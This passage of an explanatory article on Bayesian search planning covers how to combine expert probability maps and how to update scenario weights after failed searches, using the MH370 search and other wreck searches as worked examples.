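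The 30% is too high because it doesn't account for how well each analyst predicted the failure. The first gave the failure a 40% chance and the second about 78%. If the analysts treat their two maps as scenarios and update the weights accordingly, the weights become 0.34 and 0.66, and linear pooling gives 23% whether they pool before or after updating on the failure.

If one expert gives a cell zero probability, logarithmic pooling gives it zero whatever the others think, while linear pooling only lowers its probability. With logarithmic pooling, a careless zero from one team member can therefore rule out the true location.

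To combine separate evidence, planners have to multiply their likelihoods, because neither kind of pooling adds the evidence up. Suppose two planners start from the same 20% for cell A. Each then learns something different that is four times as probable if the object is in A than if it is elsewhere. Both planners move to 50%, so both kinds of pooling give 50%. But the starting odds were 1 to 4, and two factors of four raise them to 4 to 1, so the right answer is 80%. Multiplying the planners' final maps wouldn't give 80% either, because it would count their shared starting point twice.

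Teams should exchange evidence before they combine numbers. Once everyone knows the same facts, averaging their distributions (linear pooling) suits a disagreement about which account is true, because the average still gives some probability to each account's location. The averaging step in the Mattson method is therefore reasonable after a discussion, but it is a poor substitute for one.

Logarithmic pooling works well when experts are estimating the same quantity and differ only a little, such as two oceanographers who put a current at 1.2 and 1.4 knots. It gives one bell curve between the two estimates. If the estimates are far apart, that curve covers a range that neither expert thinks likely.

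### Flight 370: simulated paths as the prior

Davey, Gordon and colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group kept averaging and multiplying separate when they mapped the likely position of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. They simulated many possible flights, then multiplied the probability of each by the likelihood of the satellite data given that flight. *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370* (2016) describes the work.

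Each simulated flight started from a radar position at 18:01 UTC. The last radar position, at 18:22, was taken at very long range and was probably less accurate, so the team didn't use its numbers. After 18:01, the simulated aircraft flew on autopilot and changed course, speed or altitude at random times, with turns of up to 180° in either direction. Its speed stayed between 73% and 84% of the speed of sound, the range experts thought the fuel would allow for a flight of that length.

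The team didn't know how often the aircraft had maneuvered, so they drew a separate average time between maneuvers for each simulated flight, from six minutes to ten hours. Averages of less than an hour had a 50% chance before the team applied the satellite data and a 3% chance afterward. Most of the simulated flights that remained turned south once and then flew nearly straight. The team used the data to weight frequent and infrequent maneuvering, so they didn't have to set those weights by hand.

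In the prior, the simulated flights spread out in all directions. The satellite data later led ships to search an area that had been one of the less probable parts of that map.

### What the satellite signals added

The satellite signals all came from one flight, so the true path has to fit every one of them. Each signal's delay gives a ring of possible positions. Averaging these rings, as if only one of them could be right, would have given some probability to places the aircraft had left hours before the flight ended.

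On earlier flights by the same aircraft, the delay errors for the most common type of message had a standard deviation of 29 microseconds. Radio waves travel 8.7 km in that time. The delay covers the trip to the aircraft and back, so the error in the aircraft's distance from the satellite is half that, about 4.3 km.

Multiplying distributions compounds small misfits. A simulated flight that misses one ring by two standard deviations has 14% of the likelihood of a flight that fits exactly. A flight that misses five rings by that much has only 0.005% of that likelihood.

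The frequency of each signal depends on the aircraft's speed and direction. Stone gives the error as 4.3 hertz, which the Australian team measured after removing outliers. The team used 7 hertz in its calculations because the equipment also had a bias that drifted during flights. The team treated this bias as an unknown constant for the whole flight and estimated it separately for each simulated path. Otherwise, multiplying the likelihoods would have counted one shared error as several independent ones.

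A single frequency measurement leaves the speed uncertain by about 50 knots and the direction by about 40°. But the frequencies were enough to determine whether the aircraft had gone north or south, while the delays alone fit both directions. At 18:39, someone on the ground telephoned the aircraft and got no answer, but the attempt left a frequency in the log. For paths heading north at that time, the predicted frequency differs from the recorded one by more than ten standard deviations.

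If the errors followed a bell curve, an analyst who had begun 99% sure of the northern route would now give it less than one chance in a billion billion. Large errors were more common than a bell curve predicts, so that figure is too extreme, but even much weaker evidence would have outweighed the analyst's initial confidence. The call also narrowed the time of the turn to the 11 minutes after 18:28, when a signal still fitted the earlier northwesterly course.

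Once the southern route was established, the frequencies hardly changed the shape of the map, so it matters little whether the error was 4.3 or 7 hertz. The team tried several values and found that only an unrealistically small error, below 1 hertz, would have made a difference.

### How well the method did on other flights

The team tested the method on six flights with known positions, including four by the same aircraft, using ten sets of roughly hourly signals from each flight. In all 60 tests, the aircraft's true position fell inside the region to which the method gave an 85% probability. The team concluded that its maps were slightly too cautious, because an 85% region should contain the true position in only about 50 of 60 tests.

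The 60 tests support the method less strongly than 60 independent tests would, because the ten sets of signals from each flight share the same route and the same errors in the wind data. The results are closer to six tests. A perfectly calibrated method would succeed on all six flights 38% of the time. All six were ordinary airline flights, so they couldn't test how well the simulation represents a flight on which something had gone badly wrong.

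### Assumptions that work as scenarios

Treating an assumption as certain means giving one scenario a weight of 1 and its alternatives a weight of 0. Davey and colleagues list their assumptions, so readers can see what they left out.

| Assumption | Alternative without a weight | Effect on the map if the alternative is true |
|---|---|---|
| The radar track belongs to Flight 370 | It belongs to another aircraft | The map is invalid; without the radar data, the search zone is larger and reaches farther north |
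| The autopilot flew the aircraft between maneuvers | A pilot steered by hand throughout | The path could wander more |
| Turns happened at random | A pilot followed a plan | Complicated routes become more probable |
| The speed stayed within the chosen range | The aircraft flew slower or faster | Slower flights end farther north, faster ones farther south |

The third assumption is that the turns were random. Several random turns rarely cancel out, so the simulation produced few paths that turned repeatedly and still matched every ring. Treating such paths as improbable was correct if the turns were random. But a pilot who planned a detour would not turn at random, so that scenario would need its own distribution of paths and its own weight. The team judged manual control of the whole flight possible but highly unlikely. A weight of 0.02 would have expressed that judgment better than a weight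 of zero.

Gartland (2026), in *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370*, reports that some investigators doubt the satellite data itself, and that some of them are not convinced the aircraft reached the southern Indian Ocean. The map also gives no weight to the scenario that it ended up elsewhere. That scenario probably deserves very little, because the wing part found on Réunion Island shows that the aircraft ended up somewhere from which debris could drift there.

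### The last few minutes

The simulated flights end at 00:19, when the aircraft sent its last signal, probably after it had run out of fuel. It was still in the air, so the analysts needed another distribution for how far it travelled before impact. In simulator tests of uncontrolled descents, the aircraft was very likely to hit the water within 15 nautical miles of where the descent began. With a pilot at the controls, it could have glided about 100 nautical miles.

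On the advice of accident investigators, Davey and colleagues used one curve for both uncontrolled descents and glides, without specifying how much weight each has. The curve is constant out to 15 nautical miles, then falls off like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. As a density over the map, it puts about 7% of the probability inside the 15-mile disc and almost 40% beyond 50 miles, because the outer rings cover much more sea. Stone describes a much tighter distribution, in which every flight ended within 20 nautical miles of its position at 00:19 and most ended within 10. This distribution gives a long glide zero probability.

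Separate scenarios would have made the choice visible and let the search results revise it. Suppose an uncontrolled descent, with a weight of 0.8, always ends within 25 nautical miles of the last ring. A glide, with a weight of 0.2, is equally likely to end at any distance up to 100 miles on either side. Ships then search the full length of the strip within 25 miles of the ring, with a detection probability of 0.95, and find nothing. The weights become

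uncontrolled: 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04

glide: 0.2 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.15

After rescaling, the glide scenario has a weight of 79%. Planners who had assumed an uncontrolled descent would see no reason to search farther from the ring, so they would move along it or search the same strip again.

### The part of the wing

To calculate a likelihood from the wing part found on Réunion Island, the team needed the probability that debris from each possible crash site would be there 508 days later. It used 30 years of tracks from drifting buoys released to measure currents. There were too few tracks, so the team made many longer ones by joining pieces of tracks that had passed close to one another.

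For each place in the search area, the team divided the density of buoys that later reached Réunion by the density of all buoys there, which estimates the chance that a buoy from that place would arrive. Mapping only the starting points of the buoys that reached Réunion would be misleading, because the map would show many starting points wherever there had been many buoys. The division removed nearly all the structure in that map. The likelihood was almost flat across the search area, and multiplying by it moved the distribution very slightly north.

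The analysts of Air France 447 averaged in their drift distribution with a weight of 0.3. If the team had done the same with the first map, most of that 30% of the probability would have gone to places where buoys were common.

The lack of other debris at that time was also evidence. Many buoys that passed north of the search area reached Madagascar or Tanzania within 300 days, so wreckage from a crash there should have come ashore months before anyone found the wing part. The team wrote down a formula for this likelihood but couldn't calculate it, because nobody knew what share of the pieces people would recognize and report. If people would have found an average of m pieces by then, the chance that they found none is e^(−m). Suppose 40 pieces had come ashore. If people report 2% of such pieces, m is 0.8 and the chance of no finds is 45%, which barely counts against a northern crash site.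 If they report 10%, m is 4 and the chance is 2%, which almost rules the north out. The team therefore concluded only that the north was less likely.

### Twelve years of searching

The map covered far more sea than the one for Air France 447. Stone lists a priority area of 60,000 square kilometers, a medium area of 240,000 and a wide area of 1,120,000. By November 2015, the planned search area was about 100,000 square kilometers, six times the area of the circle around Flight 447's last known position.

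Each unsuccessful search of the seabed supplied another likelihood to multiply into the map. In November 2016, analysts combined the failed sonar search with the evidence from debris and recommended searching 25,000 more square kilometers. The governments ended the search without following the recommendation.

Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, has searched since then under agreements that Malaysia will pay it only if it finds the wreck. The table uses the areas Gartland reports.

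| Period | Searcher | Seabed covered |
|---|---|---|
| To January 2017 | Australian-led search | 120,000 km² |
| 2018 | Ocean Infinity | More than 112,000 km² |
| March 2025 to January 2026, with a break | Ocean Infinity | Roughly 28,000 km² |

The last figure is the company's total since 2018, more than 140,000 square kilometers, minus the area it searched in 2018. None of these searches found the wreck.

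The search for MH370 resumed on 6 December 2026. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026), the ship *Armada 86-05* will work intermittently for 60 days in total, and 7,428.54 square kilometers remain to be searched under an agreement that runs until 30 June 2027. Schuler's *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370* (2026) gives the target as 15,000 square kilometers, which is probably the whole area in the agreement, including the half Ocean Infinity has already covered. The fee for finding the wreck is $70 million.

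Ocean Infinity has averaged about 930 square kilometers per day at sea since 2018. At that rate the remaining area would take eight days, so the schedule leaves plenty of time for bad weather, difficult seabed and second passes.

Malaysia's transport ministry says technical assessments identified the target area as the most probable location, but its announcement gave no coordinates (Edwards, 2026, *Malaysia sets out timeline as MH370 search resumes*). Gartland expects the ship to cover an unsearched strip next to an area that the independent investigators Bobby Ulich and Victor Iannello proposed, centered on 34.2° south and 93.8° east. Ships have already searched the main part of that area twice. They have also searched the main zone proposed by Jean-Luc Marchand and Patrick Blelly, a retired airline pilot, around 35.7° south.

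These proposals place the wreck in different parts of the ocean, so at most one can be right, and a planner could treat them as scenarios and average their distributions. The satellite data, the debris and every failed search are evidence about all of the proposals, so they should multiply that average. If the ship finds nothing this time, the planner would need a starting weight for each proposal to work out which one is most likely after the failed search.

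## What happens when the weights are wrong

Scenario weights come mostly from judgment, so some of them will be badly wrong. Continued searching partly corrects them, because a failed search most reduces the weights of the scenarios under which it was most likely to succeed.

### How a failed search revises the weights

Let Dₖ be the probability that a search would find the object if scenario k were true. It comes from the first section's formula for D, with the scenario distribution in place of the prior:

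Dₖ = Σ fₖ(x) × b(x, z(x))

If the search finds nothing, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the chance of failure under that scenario, then rescales:

new wₖ = wₖ(1 − Dₖ) / Σ wⱼ(1 − Dⱼ)

Suppose scenarios A and B have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and a search would find the object with probability 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B. If the search fails, A's weight times the probability of failure under A is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the same product for B is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Dividing each by their sum, 0.48, gives new weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

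The search was 4.5 times as likely to fail under B as under A, so its failure divided the odds on A by 4.5. A search equally likely to succeed under both scenarios would have left the weights unchanged, however thorough it was.

Planners tend to search first where they have put too much weight, so the mistake mainly costs time. Suppose the wreck is in cell B, but the planner gives a weight w to a scenario that puts it in A. With the first section's detection function, the best plan stays in A for

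10 × ln(w / (1 − w)) hours

This gives 4 hours for a weight of 0.6 and 22 hours for 0.9, as found earlier. The time rises to 46 hours for 0.99 and 69 hours for 0.999, and with a weight of 1 the ship never leaves.

Overestimating a sensor's chance of detection distorts scenario weights just as it distorts cell probabilities. If the search had only a 0.4 chance of success under scenario A, rather than the 0.8 the planner believed, the new weights should have been 0.5 and 0.5.

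The Coast Guard's SAROPS software uses the same rule to revise what the searchers are looking for. Kratzke and colleagues explain that a user can assign separate probabilities to a life raft and a person in the water. If the two are equally likely, and a flight would spot a raft with probability 0.8 and a person with probability 0.2, a failed flight raises the probability that the target is a person in the water from 0.5 to 0.8. Because SAROPS treats each straight leg of a search as an independent chance of detection, the error from overrating the sensor compounds with every leg.

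### When every named scenario keeps failing

Suppose the catch-all scenario starts with a weight of 0.05. Two searches each have a 0.9 chance of finding the object under any named scenario and no chance under the catch-all. After both fail, the named scenarios together have 0.95 × 0.1² = 0.0095, so the catch-all's weight becomes

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0095) ≈ 0.84

The table shows how the result depends on the starting weight.

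| Catch-all at the start | After one failure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.96 | Over 0.99 |

With the catch-all scenario at a probability of 0.84, a third search of the same places would have only a 14% chance of success. A planner who had initially given the catch-all a probability of zero would still expect a 90% chance.

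These figures assume that the two searches fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the sonar can't recognize this wreck at all, and that otherwise each search has a 94.7% chance of finding it. Each search still has a 90% chance of finding it overall, and the first failure still raises the catch-all from 0.05 to 0.34. But the second failure raises it only to 0.50, because a sonar that couldn't recognize the wreck the first time probably can't the second time either. The planner should consider searching the best area again with a different sensor before looking elsewhere.

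The same happens to the land searchers' "rest of the world", the area outside the map. Bownds, Ebersole and colleagues (1994) point out in *Reexamining The Search Management Function* that the plan most likely to succeed would also raise this area's probability the most if it failed. If the area starts with probability r and the search has an overall chance D of success, a failure raises that probability to r/(1 − D), which grows with D. If a team's probability for the area has risen from 5% to 14%, its searches together had a 64% chance of finding the person.

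Bownds and colleagues also say that a team needs an extraordinary reason to set its starting probabilities more than once. If its members vote again because a search failed, and then update the new probabilities to account for that search, they count the failure twice.

A new idea is a good reason to change the list of scenarios, and *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) gives a rule for adding it. The analysts take the new scenario's weight out of the catch-all and keep the ratios among the old scenarios unchanged. Suppose someone thinks of a new scenario after the two failures, and the analysts judge that it deserves half of the catch-all's 0.84. The new scenario and the catch-all then have 0.42 each, and the old scenarios still share 0.16. If the ships have already covered part of the area the new scenario implies, the analysts should return to the original weights,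 give the new scenario half of the catch-all's 0.05, and update for both failures again.

Under certain conditions, ordinary Bayesian updating is guaranteed to lead the analyst to the true hypothesis, given enough evidence. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method of adding scenarios loses this guarantee, and offers a variant that keeps a version of it. In a search that must end when the money runs out, having some weight available for a new scenario usually matters more than the guarantee.

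### The chance of success where the object really is

Hong uses "subjective detection probability" for the success rate that a planner gets by averaging over the map, and "true detection probability" for the success rate at the object's actual location.

Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, proves that for almost any probability map, some other map would have led to a plan with a higher true detection probability at every moment. If some cell has a higher probability than the one containing the object, swapping their probabilities moves effort to the object's cell without changing the total effort. The main exception is a plan that already spends all its effort in the object's cell. The theorem can't help anyone choose a map, because making the swap requires knowing where the object is.

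If the object lies outside the map, its true detection probability is zero. Hong gives the initial model for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 as an example. If every cell has the same probability and the sensor works equally well everywhere, the best plan spreads the effort evenly. The estimated and true detection probabilities are then equal, as long as the object is on the map.

In the 2026 article, Hong compares two ways of handling conflicting scenarios. The planner can average the scenario distributions and make one plan from the mixture, or make the best plan for each scenario and average the plans.

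Suppose there are two cells, and effort y in the correct one finds the object with probability 1 − e^(−y). The first scenario gives cell 1 a probability of 0.99 and has a weight of 0.75. The second gives it 0.17 and has a weight of 0.25. The mixture gives cell 1

0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.17 = 0.785

Once the total effort E exceeds 4.6, every plan includes a search of both cells. The chance of failure is then e^(−E/2) times a coefficient given in the table.

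| Where the object is | Plan built on the mixture | Average of the two scenario plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Cell 2 | 1.91 | 4.60 |
| Average, with 0.785 on cell 1 | 0.82 | 1.16 |

With a total effort of 6, the averaged plan reduces the chance of missing an object in cell 1 from 2.6% to 1.1%, but raises it in cell 2 from 10% to 23%. Hong reports only the result for cell 1. The averaged plan does better there because it spends more effort on that cell, and a plan that never searched cell 2 would do even better. When the two cells are weighted by the planner's stated beliefs, the plan built on the mixture necessarily has the lower overall chance of missing the object.

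In this example, the averaged plan is exactly the best plan for the map produced by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies the scenarios' maps and gives cell 1 a probability of 0.955. But only one scenario can be true, so the planner should average the maps instead, which gives cell 1 0.785. The planner therefore has no good reason to average the plans, even though doing so sometimes turns out well.

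Both of Hong's examples contain a slip. The published version of the two-cell case uses the detection function 1 − e^(−0.3y) but omits a factor of 1/0.3 when dividing the effort, so it gives coefficients of 0.82 and 0.63 for cell 1 instead of 0.52 and 0.22. Correcting this slip widens the gap that Hong describes.

The slip in the other example matters more. That example uses two equally weighted bell curves with the same center and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, and it assumes that the object lies exactly at the center. Hong treats the mixture as a single bell curve, but a mixture of two curves with different widths isn't one. The real mixture is about 4.5 times as dense at the center as Hong's curve, so the best plan for it puts much more effort there. That plan beats the averaged plan until the chance of missing the object has fallen to about 1%, which reverses Hong's conclusion for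 most of the search.

### Why unlimited effort is little comfort

Hong also proves that even when the weights are poor, the true detection probability of the best plan approaches 1 as effort grows without limit. This requires that the map give the true location a positive probability density and that enough effort in the right place make detection certain.

But "eventually" can be longer than most search budgets allow. Suppose a wreck lies 10 nautical miles from a navigational fix, and a ship sweeps 5 square nautical miles per hour, following Koopman's plan of searching a disc that grows outward from the fix. If the analyst sets the standard deviation σ at 5 nautical miles, the disc reaches the wreck after about 63 hours. If σ is 2.5, it takes 251 hours, and if σ is 1, it takes 1,571 hours, or more than two months. The theorem holds for all three values of σ.

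The second condition can fail too. If the wreck lies in a canyon that the sonar can't reach, more passes with the same equipment may never find it.

### How much a wrong weight costs

Wrong weights do little harm if they lead to almost the same plan as the right ones. In the first section's example, a planner with 20 hours gave cell A a probability of 0.6 and spent about 12 hours there and 8 in B. The table shows how this plan would perform if the evidence supported a different probability.

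| Probability A should have had | Success with the plan for 0.6 | Success with the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59.4% | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.7 | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| 0.9 | 68.5% | 77.8% |

An error of 0.1 in a weight lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, because moving an hour between cells makes little difference when the division is already close to the best one. An error of 0.3 lowers it by 7 to 9 points. A team therefore gains more from checking whether a weight could be 0.9 than from arguing over whether it should be 0.55 or 0.60.

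Analysts can test whether the weights matter in a particular search by redrawing the map with other plausible weights. This check, known as sensitivity analysis, needs no new simulation.

Suppose there are three scenarios, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and four areas of equal size. The analysts think the first weight could be from 0.3 to 0.7, the second from 0.1 to 0.5 and the third from 0.1 to 0.4. The last column shows the lowest and highest probability for each area across all allowed sets of weights.

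| Area | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 | Original map | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50% | 5% | 10% | 28.5% | 19.5–37.5% |
| Center | 30% | 35% | 30% | 31.5% | 30.5–32.5% |
| South | 10% | 55% | 10% | 23.5% | 14.5–32.5% |
| East | 10% | 5% | 50% | 16.5% | 11.5–25.5% |

The center never ranks lower than second, although no scenario makes it the most likely area. A planner can send the ship there first while the analysts still disagree. The north's probability could be anywhere from a fifth to more than a third, so evidence about the first scenario would help most in deciding how long to spend in the north.

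To find an area's lowest and highest probabilities, the analysts only need to try the sets of weights in which as many weights as possible are at their limits. This works because the probability changes linearly as weight moves from one scenario to another. After a failed search, the analysts should revise each set of weights separately and then compare the maps.

Sensitivity analysis takes little computing time, but the analysts must still decide which weights are plausible, and if no area keeps a high probability across those weights, they must choose where to search. All the maps use the same list of scenarios and the same simulations, so they can agree closely and still be wrong. The Air France 447 analysts, whose method Stone and colleagues describe, went beyond changing the three weights in their prior by drawing a second map that assumed neither beacon was working.

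### Using a range instead of a single weight

An analyst who can't choose between weights of 0.4 and 0.8 may keep the whole range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set of probabilities to a committee in which each member holds one of them and updates it by Bayes' rule when evidence arrives.

This differs from being unsure of one's own opinion. An analyst who thinks 0.4 and 0.8 are equally reasonable could average them and use 0.6, but supporters of ranges think poor evidence may not justify any particular average. They can also defend the preference for known probabilities in the earlier example with areas R, S and T.

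Suppose the committee's members give scenario A weights ranging from 0.4 to 0.8, and the search described at the start of this section fails. Their weights for A then fall to between 0.13 and 0.47. The members disagreed before the search about which scenario was more likely, but now they all favor B.

A range can also widen. Two such failures change a range of 0.90 to 0.99 into one of 0.31 to 0.83, because the odds at the top of the first range were 11 times the odds at the bottom, even though the probabilities looked similar. Readers who saw only the first range would not know how quickly the analysts could come to disagree.

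If the weight could be anything between 0 and 1, a failed search won't narrow that range unless it rules out a scenario, because every updated weight in the range can be reached from some starting weight. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder examines it as a problem for ranges in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. To learn anything from the search, the analyst has to exclude some extreme weights first, which again takes judgment.

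Ranges also make it harder to choose a plan. *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?*, a forum post, describes a rule called maximality. Under this rule, the planner prefers one plan to another only if it is better under every probability in the range, and may choose any plan to which no other is preferred. With 20 hours and a range of 0.4 to 0.8 for cell A, the rule excludes plans that spend less than 8 or more than 17 hours in A, but the planner must still choose among the rest.

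The philosopher Adam Elga has argued that using a range of probabilities instead of a single number can lead to bad sequences of decisions. Suppose the analyst is offered two tickets, one after the other, for $45 each. The first pays $100 if the wreck is in A, and the second pays $100 if it is in B. If A's probability ranges from 0.4 to 0.8, the first ticket is worth between $40 and $80 and the second between $20 and $60, so the analyst may refuse both. Buying both would have guaranteed a profit of $10. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga's argument falls short. In practice, a planner can avoid the problem by deciding on the whole schedule at once rather than one day at a time.

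### Planning for the worst case or the least regret

A planner with a range of weights needs a stronger rule to pick one plan. The worst-case rule picks the plan with the highest minimum chance of success across the range. The regret rule measures how far each plan falls short of the best plan for each weight, then picks the plan whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table shows both rules applied to 20 hours of searching, with A's probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

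| Rule | Hours in A and B | Success if A has 0.4 | Success if A has 0.8 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10 and 10 | 63.2% | 63.2% | 7.4 points |
| Least regret | 12.2 and 7.8 | 60.6% | 67.3% | 3.3 points |
| Single weight of 0.6 | 12 and 8 | 61.0% | 67.0% | 3.6 points |

The worst-case plan has the same chance of success wherever the wreck is, but it doesn't use the evidence that favors A. The regret plan is almost the same as the plan for a single weight of 0.6, so the extra calculation gains very little here. It would gain more if the plan based on the middle of the range were far from the best compromise.

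The worst-case rule reduces the chance of success much more when the planner guards against every possible location. If there are 100 cells that are equally easy to search and 20 hours to search them, spreading the time evenly gives a 2% chance of success. If the evidence gives one cell a probability of 20%, spending all 20 hours there raises that chance to 17%. Planners who use the rule should leave out possibilities that have almost no support.

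The rule makes more sense against an opponent who hides deliberately. *Robust search policies against an intelligent evader*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, shows how a searcher can randomize where to look next to minimize the expected cost of finding such an opponent. It also gives a policy for searches that may stop without warning. A wreck doesn't move to wherever the planner has assigned the fewest hours, so planning as if it did is usually too cautious.

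*Searching for Multiple Objects in Multiple Locations* (2017) applies regret to a game with two objects hidden in four boxes, which cost 100, 10, 1 and 0.99 to search. The hider's payoff is the searcher's regret, which comes from opening empty boxes. The hider's best strategy gives some probability to every arrangement except the one that puts both objects in the two most expensive boxes. These worst-case probabilities come from the search costs, not from evidence about where the objects are, so a planner shouldn't treat them as estimates of the objects' locations.

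A planner can also decide how far to trust a predicted location. *Search Games with Predictions* (2024) studies the trade-off between finding the object quickly if the prediction is right and limiting the delay if it is wrong. In one of its games, the searcher checks the predicted boxes for k rounds before cycling through all of them. The planner still has to judge how much weight to give the prediction, but does so by choosing k. For example, if a look in the right box has a 75% chance of finding the object, two early rounds are justified when the predicted boxes are 16 times as likely as usual, relative to the others.

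Sisso, Shima and Ben-Haim (2016), in *Info-Gap Approach to Multi Agent Search Under Severe Uncertainty*, look for the plan that can tolerate the largest error in the probability map and still achieve a chance of success the planner is willing to accept. In one example, four cells have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35. The plan with the highest expected success searches only the first and last cells and succeeds with probability 0.67. A more robust plan moves some of the search time from these two cells to the third.

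Sisso and colleagues report that the robust plan lowers expected success to 0.64. If the planner requires a success rate of only 0.2, the plan raises the total map error it can tolerate from 0.55 to 0.63. Recalculating from their search times gives an expected success of 0.65 and a tolerable error of 0.62, so the loss and the gain are both slightly smaller. Their model allows the object to be outside all four cells, so this tolerance also gives some protection against a missing scenario.

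The plan with the highest expected success is the more robust one if the planner requires a success rate above about 0.53. Which plan is most robust also depends on how the planner describes the possible errors. Limiting the total error across the map produced a plan that spread the effort over more cells. A larger example, with 15 cells, limited the error in each cell separately, and there lowering the required success rate concentrated the effort in fewer cells. At a required rate of 0.1, the plan designed for that rate tolerated only 1% more error than the plan designed for 0.5, which had about 50% higher expected success.

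## How well such priors have done

Robust plans guard against a wrong map. Once someone finds the object, analysts can check how wrong the map was. They can look up three things:

- the probability that the map gave to the cell where the object lay
- the share of the map's area that ranked above that cell, which is how much a search in order of probability would have covered first
- the logarithmic score, which compares the cell's probability p with the probability u it would have on a blank map, where every cell is equal

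log score = log₂(p / u)

The score is in bits. Each bit means the probability of the true cell doubled relative to a blank map. A negative score means a blank map would have been better, and a map that gave the true cell zero probability scores minus infinity.

Suppose a map has 100 equal cells. The most probable cell has a probability of 20%, the next five have 8% each, the next four have 4% each, and the other 90 share the remaining 24%. The wreck is found in one of the 4% cells. Six cells rank above it and four tie for the next place, so on average a search would cover about (6 + 4/2) / 100 = 8% of the area first. The log score is log₂(0.04 / 0.01) = 2 bits.

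A bolder analyst might rank the cells in the same order but put 80% in the best one.

| | First map | Bolder map |
|---|---|---|
| Best cell | 20% | 80% |
| True cell | 4% | 0.5% |
| Area ranked above the true cell | 8% | 8% |
| Log score | 2 bits | −1 bit |

The log score tests the probabilities themselves, not just their order. A planner needs those probabilities to divide search hours between cells. Analysts also have a reason to report the probabilities they believe, because they expect their best average score when they do.

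Both the share of area and the log score depend on how much unlikely ground the map includes. Doubling the map's area by adding implausible cells halves the share and adds one bit to the score, so both measures are comparable only between maps with the same boundary.

### Why one score shows little

Suppose one analyst gives cell A a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, with the rest in B. If the wreck is in A, they score 0.85 and 0.26 bits respectively. If it is in B, they score −2.32 and −0.32. If the wreck is in A in six out of ten cases with similar evidence, the first analyst averages −0.42 bits and the second averages 0.03, but the first scores higher in six of the ten, so a single case will probably favor the worse analyst.

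The search for Air France 447 gives a real example. The wreck lay 6.5 nautical miles from the last known position. At that distance, the even spread has a density of 0.020% per square nautical mile, and the curve based on past accidents has 0.179%. Each had a weight of 0.35, so the prior that Stone and colleagues used gave the spot at least

0.35 × 0.020% + 0.35 × 0.179% ≈ 0.070%

even if the drift distribution added nothing. That is 3.5 times the density of a blank map of the 40-mile circle, or 1.8 bits.

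The accident curve alone would have scored 3.2 bits, so the analysts turned out not to need the even spread. But if the aircraft had come down 30 miles out, the curve would have scored −6.5 bits, while the even spread would have kept the mixture from scoring below −1.5.

With many cases, analysts can average the scores to reduce the effect of luck. They can also check whether the probabilities are accurate. If each map marks a region with a 50% chance of holding the object, about half of those regions should hold it. The tests on six ordinary flights, done for the Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 search, were a small check of this kind.

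### The main searches compared

Few accounts include the probability that the prior gave to the correct cell, so the table has many gaps. The Air France 447 figures are for the prior before it was updated for the failed searches. The figure for the area ranked as more likely than the wreck's location leaves out the drift distribution.

| Search | Map made before the find? | Probability at the true place | Area ranked above it | Log score | Found by |
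|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scorpion*, 1968 | Yes | – | – | – | The search |
| *Central America*, 1988 | Yes | At most 7.3% in a two-mile square | – | At most 4.7 bits | The search |
| Steve Fossett's aircraft, 2008 | Probably | – | – | – | A hiker |
| Air France 447, 2011 | Yes | At least 0.07% per square nautical mile | About 3% | At least 1.8 bits | The search |
| Bill Ewasko, 2022 | Yes | – | – | – | Backpackers |
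| Flight 370 | Yes | – | – | – | Not found |

The well-known figure for the *Scorpion*, 260 yards from the most probable cell, is not one of the three measures. A wreck just outside that cell may lie in a cell with a much lower probability.

Nobody can fully score the probability map for Flight 370 until the wreck is found, but a failed search provides some evidence about a map's accuracy. Suppose one map puts 90% of its probability in an area and a rival puts 50% there. Ships then search the area, with a 95% chance of detecting the wreck if it is there, and find nothing. The probability of finding nothing was 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 14.5% under the first map and 52.5% under the second, so the failed search favors the second map by 1.9 bits.

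### Steve Fossett's aircraft

The adventurer Steve Fossett disappeared on 3 September 2007 during a solo pleasure flight in Nevada. Private parties and several government agencies searched for him without success. Keller (2010, *Applying optimal search theory to inland SAR*) built several scenarios from field data, combined them into a prior, and updated it to account for the failed searches so that it could guide later ones. About a year after the disappearance, a hiker came across the wreck in the eastern Sierra Nevada, in California.

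Any scenario in which the aircraft stayed in Nevada was therefore wrong. How well the prior did depends on how much weight the other scenarios had, but Keller's abstract doesn't give the weights or the probability the prior assigned to the crash site.

The map didn't lead anyone to Fossett's aircraft, yet Stone included the case under "successful applications" in his 2017 talk. Keller was right to leave it out of the equivalent list in her 2015 talk.

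A chance find is a fairer test of a probability map than a find by the search itself. Searchers look mostly where their map shows a high probability, so the objects they recover tend to lie there. A hiker who wasn't following the map could have come across the wreck in a low-probability area.

### Bill Ewasko

Bill Ewasko, aged 65, went for a day hike in Joshua Tree National Park, California, on 24 June 2010 and never returned. The only later clue was a single signal from his phone, which put it about 10.6 miles from a cell tower (eukaryote, 2024, *Recommendation*). Every point at that distance was miles from where he was likely to be, given the location of his car.

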